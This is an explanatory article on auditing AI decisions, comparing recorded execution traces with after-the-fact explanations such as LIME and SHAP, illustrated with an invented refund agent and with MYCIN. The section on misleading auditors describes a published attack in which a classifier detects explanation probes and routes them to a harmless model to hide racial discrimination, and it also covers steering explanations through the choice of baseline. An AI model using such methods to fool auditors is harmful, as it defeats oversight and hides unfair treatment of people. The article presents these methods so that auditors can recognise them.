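# Auditing AI decisions: recorded traces compared with explanations made afterwards

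## What does it mean to audit a decision made by an AI system?

An audit of an AI decision examines how an AI system reached a particular outcome and whether that outcome followed the applicable rules. The auditor is usually someone outside the system, such as a regulator, an expert for a court, or a compliance team in the company that runs it. Software may record some of the evidence as the system makes the decision. Other evidence is produced later, when someone applies a separate method to explain the outcome or asks the system why it acted as it did.

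Research has long concentrated on explanations made after the decision. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade of work on "explainable AI" that mostly took a single prediction and related it back to its inputs. Records made during the decision have become more important as AI agents have spread. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Agents take many steps, some of which move money. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists processing refunds among the jobs a business might give to an agent.

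In an invented case of that kind, a shop's support agent receives a refund request for an order that is 34 days old. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, or within 45 if the item is faulty. The agent refuses because 34 is more than 30, and the customer complains. The customer had reported a fault on day 12, but the agent never read the note of this in the shop's customer records. Although the note didn't prove there was a fault, it was a reason to check. If the fault was real, the shop owed the customer a refund.

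Whoever handles the complaint needs to know what the agent did and what it had read by the time it refused. They also need to know whether it considered another response, such as a handover to a human, and whether the refusal complied with the policy. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start with a similar problem in *Auditable Agents*. An office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on someone's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. They argue that in most deployed agent systems, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible.

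### Why an auditor cannot just read the rules

The audit might be short if the software were conventional. A programmer would have written the refund rule as a line of code, and an auditor could read that line and see that it checks a field called "faulty".

A language model contains no such line. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to improve its performance. Nobody writes the resulting patterns by hand. To generate text, software converts the input into tokens (integers that stand for words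 or pieces of words), and the network does arithmetic on them layer by layer to produce a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Some of that arithmetic made a refusal more probable than an approval in the invented case, but no part of it is labelled "refund window".

Researchers can sometimes find a readable rule inside a model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One task was to close a quoted piece of text in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a circuit that did this with two neurons and one operation that retrieves the opening mark. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model,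 and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Matching quotation marks is much simpler than applying a refund policy, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that these models are much smaller than leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

### The agent loop

The text passing into and out of a model is much easier to follow than the arithmetic inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The surrounding software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and anything else the developers include. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the software carries out, such as a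 database query. After a tool call, the software adds the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a final message.

Codex's requests to the model are stateless, and each one includes the accumulated context. The model can therefore use information from earlier steps only if it is in the text it receives now. That text has a maximum length. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Bolin explains, Codex replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted list of items. An auditor who has the full history of a long session may therefore not have the text that the model received at a given step.

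In the invented refund case the loop is short:

| Step | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message enters the context | Request for a refund |
| 2 | Tool call to the order database | Result: the order is 34 days old |
| 3 | Tool call to the policy store | Result: 30 days, or 45 if the item is faulty |
| 4 | Final message to the customer | Refusal: the order is past the 30-day limit |

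No step fetches the customer's notes, so the fault report never enters the context and the model generates its refusal without it.

### What a record made during the decision contains

The table is a crude execution trace, which is a time-ordered record, written while a system runs, of the steps it took and their inputs and outputs. Real traces are longer and messier. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes raw traces that mix actions and tool outputs with timestamps, intermediate states and details specific to the software that wrote them. They also contain call identifiers, which let a reader match each request to its result.

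A memory-access log is the part of a trace that records which stored items the system read or wrote, which version of each, and when. For the invented refusal, it would list the order record and the policy text. The version matters because the shop may have rewritten its policy between the refusal and the complaint. The log would have no line for the day-12 note, but an auditor reading the log alone would see two sensible lookups and no sign of a problem. To find the omission, someone would have to compare the log with what the customer records held at the time.

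A rejected alternative is an option the system generated or evaluated during a decision but did not choose. If the model had drafted an offer of store credit and the agent had then dropped it in favour of the refusal, the draft would be a rejected alternative. A full refund would not count if the system never generated or evaluated it, even if it seemed obvious to the customer. The shop has a different fault to fix if its agent evaluated a refund under the 45-day clause and rejected it than if the agent never evaluated one. A decision trace is an execution trace with enough records of memory access and alternatives to reconstruct one decision.

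### Explanations made afterwards

Suppose the shop kept no trace, and a week later a manager asks the agent why it refused the refund. The agent replies that the order was 34 days old and the policy allows refunds within 30 days. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced afterwards, either by asking the system or by a separate method such as attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The reply is accurate, but it omits the 45-day clause and the unread note. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if the old conversation is not in its context, it reconstructs a reason from the order and the policy, much as a new employee would if asked about a colleague's decision.

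Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) supply the standard vocabulary for judging such accounts in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's outputs. Its explanations will sound right but may not match anything the other model computed. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and imagine a judge relying on one when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. In the invented refund case, the equivalent would be a statement that the agent had checked for fault reports and found none, which would satisfy most readers and close a complaint that should have stayed open.

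Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does not help, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and so rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

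For agents, part of the problem is easier to solve than that suggests. A complete memory-access log would show whether the agent looked for fault reports, since that happens in the agent's loop. But the log doesn't record the network's arithmetic, so it can't show whether the 30-day clause tipped the network towards refusal.

A trace is evidence made during the decision, and a post-hoc explanation is a claim made about it later. Neither is correct just because of when it was made. A trace can be incomplete or wrong because logging software dropped a failed call or an operator edited the file. Even if every line of the hypothetical trace were correct, the auditor would still not know why the agent never fetched the notes. A later explanation may be correct, and may draw on facts that no trace recorded.

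Vineis and colleagues combine the two by generating post-hoc explanations from traces. Their software splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step it marks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as resolved and whether the trace holds evidence that it is, keeping what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned. Each mark of "satisfied" must point to a specific entry in the trace. In the invented case, one requirement would be to establish whether the item was faulty. The refusal treats that as resolved, but nothing in the trace supports it, so the software should report a mismatch. In their evaluations, human and automated judges rated the resulting narratives more faithful than those from a model that was simply given the trace and asked to explain it. However, the judges were rating faithfulness to the trace, and a perfectly faithful explanation can still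 lack anything the trace failed to record.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal. A system is accountable when an auditor can tell whether it followed the policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to make those judgments. They divide it into five dimensions, including the integrity of the record. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

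This sense of accountability is narrower than the everyday one. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Poor records do not remove that responsibility, but they make it impossible to show whether anything went wrong, and where.

A check against policy can also fail to produce an answer. For Nian and colleagues, a machine-checkable rule has three possible results when an auditor applies it to a record: comply, violate, or undecidable. The result is undecidable when the record lacks a field that the rule needs, and logging more events of other kinds does not fix this. Under the invented policy, a refund is due if the order is at most 30 days old, or if it is at most 45 days old and the item is faulty. At 20 days a refund is due whether or not the item is faulty, and at 50 days none is due in either case. At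 34 days the answer depends on whether the item was faulty. The trace does not record that, so an auditor cannot tell from the trace alone whether the refusal broke the policy.

Such evidence would still be needed if models behaved better. Nian and colleagues point out that many failures arise in the parts around the model, including tools, outside services and human approvals. The invented refusal may well be one of them, since the order was indeed past the 30-day limit and the missing fact was in a database that no step queried.

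### One decision and the average

Auditing a decision differs from testing a system, which means running it on many cases and counting the results. If the invented shop tested its agent on 1,000 old refund requests and found 990 correct answers, the result would help it decide whether to keep the agent. The customer with the 34-day order still would not know whether this refusal was one of the mistakes. Submitting the request again would not help much either, because the software picks tokens by probability and the same context can lead to a different answer. Conversely, one trace cannot show how often the agent overlooks customer notes.

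Chaduvula and colleagues found this difference when they compared ways of diagnosing agents on two benchmarks, one of them a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks. A language model judged each run from its trace, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. On average across runs, failures to keep consistent track of the state of the task were 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones, and were associated with a 49% lower probability of success. Attribution methods could also identify the broad kinds of behaviour associated with success overall, but they did not reliably identify which rule a particular failed run had broken, whereas the language model's reading of that run's trace consistently did. The comparison was a little uneven because attribution methods were built for single predictions,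 not runs of many steps. The trace-based diagnoses also depend on the language model having read the traces correctly.

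## How well do explanations made afterwards describe the decision?

Most attribution methods suit systems simpler than agents. These systems take a fixed list of inputs, called features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and return a score or a label. An auditor can use two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, even on a system that kept no records, because they only require running the system on different inputs and reading the outputs.

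### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain why a classifier gave a document a certain label, LIME works as follows:

1. It represents the document in terms a person can read, such as a list of the words present.
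2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some words removed at random.
3. It runs every copy through the classifier and notes the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

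$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent words, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If the classifier behaves erratically even close to the original case, no linear model will describe it well, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is. The readable terms may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to colour across the whole picture, which a list of important patches can't show.

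### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and a base value, which is the output to expect if none of the features were known. The score for feature $i$ is

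$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how far the output moves when feature $i$ appears, and averages that movement over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

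Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties: the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the base value, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three, but a variant called Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights to produce Shapley values.

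The proof assumes $v$ is already defined, which leaves a large gap because most models cannot run with a feature missing. Whoever computes the scores has to substitute other values, perhaps drawn from past cases or taken from a single baseline case.

### One refusal, three explanations

The invented refund case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a simple system with no 45-day cut-off replaces the agent. It outputs 1 (refusal) if the claim is late (L) and no fault is on record (N), and 0 (refund) otherwise. Both conditions hold for the 34-day order, so the output is 1.

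If neither condition holds for the baseline claim and SHAP reveals L first, the output stays at 0, because a fault is still on record. Revealing N then moves the output to 1, so N gets all the credit. In the other order L gets it, so each averages 1/2. If the baseline claim is late but has a fault on record, revealing L changes nothing, because the baseline was already late. Revealing N moves the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so N gets all the credit.

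| Baseline claim | Score for L (late) | Score for N (no fault on record) |
|---|---|---|
| On time, fault on record | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Late, fault on record | 0 | 1 |
| On time, no fault on record | 1 | 0 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values for the same decision by the same rule. The rows differ because each compares the refusal with a different claim. A shop that wanted the refusal to look simply due to lateness could pick the last row.

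No row gives any sign of the note from day 12. N holds because the record that reached the system had no fault in it, and a method that only varies the system's inputs cannot detect that the record was incomplete. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the same point with a medical example in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. If smoking caused a disease but the data covered only things like age and blood pressure, an explanation algorithm might name age as the cause, but it could not name smoking.

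### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Even an explanation that refers only to the system's own inputs can look right and have little to do with what the system learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In one test they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. In another they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised them. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

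Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, was harder to judge. Randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map.

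Some researchers have disputed the verdicts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes their reply that the results depend on the images used, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a reformulated test on pictures that combine several objects. This may vindicate particular methods, but it doesn't justify judging a map by eye. Numerical explanations can be hard to judge too. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

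### When methods disagree

Running several explanation methods may not protect an auditor from a bad one, because the methods can disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, two methods put less than 10% of the top-ranked features in the same position in most comparisons. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

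Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of the 14 practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. The rules included preferring the more recently published method and preferring the one with better documentation. Because the sample is so small, the figure is weak evidence about the profession.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, so they should be expected. It proposes that investigators first check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then measure the approximation error in each method. It counts a disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to how methods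 mask features and how they count interactions between them, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. The three rows of the refund table would fail the baseline check. I think this work helps diagnose disagreements more than it resolves them, since somebody still has to decide which baseline suits the complaint.

Using the same explanation method also does not ensure the same explanation if a different model could have been used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions and finds that the attributions still vary with the type of model. Bordt and colleagues had already seen this on a diabetes dataset, where a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions but could get quite different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. Agreement between explanation methods does not guarantee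 that they are faithful to the model, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made such agreement a training objective, so a developer can adjust how much the methods agree.

### When someone wants to mislead the auditor

LIME and SHAP both work by feeding the model altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to hide a fully discriminatory classifier, for example one that labelled defendants as high-risk purely on the basis of race. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered copies. Their system sent real cases to the discriminatory classifier and suspected copies to a harmless one that used an irrelevant feature. The explanation methods therefore mostly measured the harmless classifier.

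They tried this on data about criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), on crime rates in US communities, and on German loan applicants. These are the shares of test cases in which the irrelevant feature displaced race or gender as the most important one:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

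The classifier disguised against SHAP matched the original's decisions on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the version built against LIME matched on all of them. The attack also depends on a reasonably accurate detector. Researchers have since worked on defences, among them *SHLIME* (2025). But a much older check, counting outcomes by race, would have exposed the LIME version without any defence, because its decisions about real people still followed race exactly.

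Bordt and colleagues think outright attacks are a smaller problem than defensible choices that skew the explanation. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank picks the model, the explanation method, its parameters and the reference data, and it can defend each choice while steering towards an explanation that suits it. In one of their examples, changing only the reference data moved nearly all of the credit from one feature to another, much as in the refund table. Code review might catch a hidden detector, but it is hard to see what a reviewer could object to in a reasonable choice of reference data.

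They conclude that an examiner who can query the system to check its explanations should skip the explanations and test its decisions. This is persuasive for questions the examiner can test directly, such as whether the system discriminates, but it is less helpful when the examiner doesn't yet know which of several hundred features to test.

### What the scores leave open

Even an honest attribution may not support the conclusions people draw from it. In the refund example, suppose the auditor doesn't know the rule and wants to learn whether a fault on record would have changed the result. With the first baseline, L and N each score 1/2, but they would get the same scores if the system refused claims that were late *or* had no fault on record. A recorded fault would have earned the customer a refund under the "and" rule but made no difference under the "or" rule. The auditor can find out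 which rule applies by submitting a late claim with a fault on record, which is the same comparison the second baseline uses.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that when features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes its score at

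$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

which is the output for this case minus the average output over the baseline. Nothing in that expression depends on whether $f$ is rising or falling at $x$. An applicant's income can have a large positive score in a model where a little more income would lower the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's problem as a test between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature increases the output and that it decreases it. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any test that uses only the scores,

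$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of being correct when each of the two hypotheses is true. A coin toss already reaches the limit on these rates, so the scores do not guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the methods work on the models people actually train, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and plain gradients, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat chance by much on images. Querying the model directly does come with a guarantee, but it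 can take many queries, roughly 20,000 in one of their examples, which checks whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) gives conditions under which explanations are informative. It starts with all the models an auditor considers possible and removes those that would have given a different output for this case. An explanation is informative if it then narrows the range of ways the remaining models could treat other cases. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, and informative if the tree has to be small. The pattern is similar for gradients and for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would flip the result.

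The refund example is a favourable case because it has only two yes-or-no inputs. Eight possible rules refuse this claim, and the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 eliminate all but "and" and "or". If the model is a large neural network and the auditor knows nothing else about it, the eliminations may tell the auditor nothing about how it treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, which gives some support to Cynthia Rudin's argument for using interpretable models in the first place. Their proofs concern tables of data. As a remedy, they suggest supplying the explanation together with evidence about how stable or simple the model is.

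### Language models

Computing SHAP exactly can be impractical for language models, because it requires running the model on every combination of present and absent features. If the invented refund agent's context consisted of four blocks (instructions, customer's message, order record and policy), that would take 16 runs. If each of 200 words were a feature, it would take 2 to the power of 200, so software has to estimate from a sample. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which applies SHAP to language models that classify financial data, gives the amount of computation as the main reason such uses remain little explored. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the words that drive a model's answer with those that drive its written explanation of the answer. An earlier comparison using SHAP had handled only about 100 examples. Switching to a variant of LIME made tens of thousands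 feasible, with some loss of precision.

Randomness is a deeper problem. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output, which is usually not true of language models. It works out which guarantees still hold in different implementations and how these trade off against speed. One response is to run each combination many times and use the proportion of refusals, but the scores then describe what made a refusal likely rather than what happened on the one run that the customer is complaining about.

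Researchers can also apply attribution methods such as SHAP inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP's scores for 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small with what happened when the researchers removed or amplified features. The model was judging whether pieces of text were positive or negative, and the features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Scores computed for individual examples were better than averaged scores at showing which way a feature pushed the result. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage came only from which features were active. GPT-2 Small is much smaller than current models, so these results may not carry over to them. The paper's advice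 not to treat agreement between attribution methods as a substitute for intervening and observing what changes probably still applies.

### What these methods are good for

One reason to use explanations made afterwards is that many systems are already running and nobody is going to rebuild them to record traces. LIME and Kernel SHAP need no access to the model's internals and no records from the time of the decision, so they may be the only methods available to an auditor who arrives after a complaint.

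People can also use explanations made afterwards to find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it recovered over 90% of those words. They then applied it to a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on web pages from elsewhere.

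Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses attributions to inspect models for unfair treatment and finds SHAP more stable than LIME for this purpose.

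In all of these cases, the explanation raised a suspicion about the model that someone could then check. Such explanations help an auditor find out whether a system relies on something it shouldn't, or which of its inputs deserve a closer look. The auditor should choose the method and the baseline, and confirm any finding by changing the input and running the system again. These methods are a poor guide to what a system read or did on a particular occasion, because they show how it responds to inputs, not the events that supplied those inputs.

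Explanations made afterwards can also help the person affected by identifying what would have changed the result. Here too, someone has to choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German credit data. In the invented refund case, the shop could truthfully tell the customer either that a claim four days earlier would have succeeded or that the claim would have succeeded with a fault on record. The first explanation would give the customer nothing to dispute. The second would show a customer who had reported a fault on day 12 that something had gone wrong.

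## What happened when expert systems explained themselves from their traces?

Researchers were already building explanations from traces in the 1970s for expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules their developers have collected from human specialists. One of the earliest to explain itself was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to advise doctors on infections. It gave an auditor much more to work with than a language model does, because anyone could read its rules and it kept a record of the ones it had tried. But a researcher who tried to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules and explanations found that they lacked much of what a student needed.

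### How MYCIN reasoned

Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of the rules in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. According to Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence that it is Neisseria. The rule's certainty factor of 0.8 measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions are definitely true.

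MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and looking for rules whose conclusions would answer it. With Rule 009 it worked roughly like this:

1. The goal is to identify the organism, so MYCIN retrieves the rules that conclude something about identity, including Rule 009.
2. Rule 009 requires a gram-negative stain, so finding out the stain becomes a goal of its own. No rule can work out the stain, so MYCIN asks the doctor.
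3. If the stain is gram-negative, MYCIN goes on to the organism's shape.
4. If the organism is round, MYCIN records Neisseria as a possibility. If it is rod-shaped, the rule fails.
5. Either way, MYCIN tries the remaining rules, because several can bear on the same answer. In one consultation its certainty that an organism was E. coli went from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74 as successive rules succeeded.

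MYCIN stored all this in a history tree, with a node for each goal. The node listed any question MYCIN had put to the doctor and the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and which condition had stopped it if not. When a rule needed a fact that MYCIN did not yet have, the goal of finding that fact became a new node underneath. Part of a published tree looks like this:

| Goal | Why MYCIN pursued it | How MYCIN pursued it |
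|---|---|---|
| Identity of ORGANISM-1 | Needed for the diagnosis | Question 7; several rules, of which Rule 003 succeeded |
| Category of ORGANISM-1 | Rule 003 needed it | Rule 037, which succeeded |
| Whether the patient caught ORGANISM-1 in hospital | Rule 037 needed it | Question 15 |

The history tree is an execution trace arranged by goal. MYCIN had to set goals and try rules to work, so its developers only had to save what it was already producing. Some modern agent architectures also produce this kind of material as they run. But MYCIN did not keep the trace at first. Southwick (1991) recounts in *Explaining reasoning* that the original program could only print an English version of the rule it was considering, as a debugging aid, and that the developers added the trace when this proved insufficient.

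### Asking why, how and why not

A doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In a dialogue that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor types WHY when prompted for whether the patient caught ORGANISM-1 in hospital. MYCIN moves one level up the tree and prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It also prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one the question is meant to settle. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up another level and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism.

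The HOW command goes down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027 and a certainty of 0.8. For the finding that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Repeated HOW questions always end at something the doctor entered or a rule that MYCIN's developers wrote.

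MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. In another example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds every rule that could have led to streptococcus, in this case only Rule 033, and looks up what prevented that rule from succeeding. Rule 033 requires a round organism, and this one was already recorded as a rod, so MYCIN never tried the rule.

MYCIN could even explain why it had not asked a question. When a user asked whether it had found out about a blood count, it replied that it had no reason to, because only Rule 109 would have used the result. That rule helps decide whether an organism is a contaminant, and nothing in the consultation had required MYCIN to determine that.

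An answer like this would have been useful in the invented refund case, where the agent's log had no line for the unread note. Suppose the shop had used MYCIN-style rules, including one that grants a refund within 45 days if the item is faulty. Asking why there was no refund would bring up that rule and the condition that was not met. If the program had concluded that the item was not faulty, asking HOW would show where that conclusion came from, and a reader could see that it did not come from the customer's notes.

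But MYCIN's explanations depended on a searchable list of rules and built-in knowledge of how the program used them, as well as on its trace, the history tree. A language model has no such list, so an agent's trace alone cannot support the same kind of answer.

### What the trace left out

Scott and colleagues reasoned that printed rules could serve as an explanation if they contained enough to show why the program took an action. William Clancey tested that condition with GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey writes that MYCIN's explanations could do surprisingly little for a student.

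One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain that information. Its trace could therefore show that it had applied the rule and that the patient was six, but not why a six-year-old shouldn't take tetracycline.

MYCIN needed only the patient's age to apply its tetracycline rule. It never used the reason for the rule, so more detailed logging would not have captured it. Clancey points out that doctors do much the same. When asked to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they normally went through. The link between tetracycline and teeth is the same for every child, so nobody needs to think it through each time.

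The reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. Clancey imagines a young patient whose infection may be fatal. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth may decide to break it, but someone who knows only the rule has no grounds for deciding either way. An auditor has a similar problem when someone complains that a system should have made an exception.

The certainty factors were also hard to interpret. Clancey found that in rules linking a cause to a disease, the number generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. Someone who sees 0.4 for an organism in a trace cannot tell how much of that number reflects the danger of missing the organism.

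MYCIN's traces also left out its strategy. Rule 543 applies to patients on steroids, and its conditions include, in this order, that the infection is meningitis and that it is bacterial. This order makes MYCIN establish the general disease before the particular kind, as part of a plan that works down from infection to specific organisms. The people who wrote the rule never recorded that plan, so the trace reproduces the sequence exactly but doesn't include the reason for it.

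MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when someone had entered each rule. If the alcoholism rule had a lower number than the steroid rule, MYCIN asked about alcoholism first, and a student might easily conclude that experienced doctors do the same. Deliberate and accidental sequences look the same in a trace, so an auditor who infers a reason from the order of events may infer one that never existed.

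Some conditions were not medical evidence. The alcoholism rule also requires the patient to be over 17, because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics and saw no point in asking about drinking. The age limit looks like a fact about meningitis when it is printed in an explanation.

MYCIN's explanations were still faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the program had used those rules, in that order, with those numbers. But justifying a decision requires showing that the steps leading to it were reasonable, and a trace can record those steps completely and accurately without showing that.

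Southwick illustrates the difference with a program that identifies a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead car engine. An explanation from the trace would consist of the report of a spluttering engine and the rule linking that symptom to the filter. A strategic explanation would be that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation would be that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Commercial tools for building expert systems mostly supplied explanations from the trace, because they had to work for any subject and had no place for the extra knowledge.

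### How much justification is enough?

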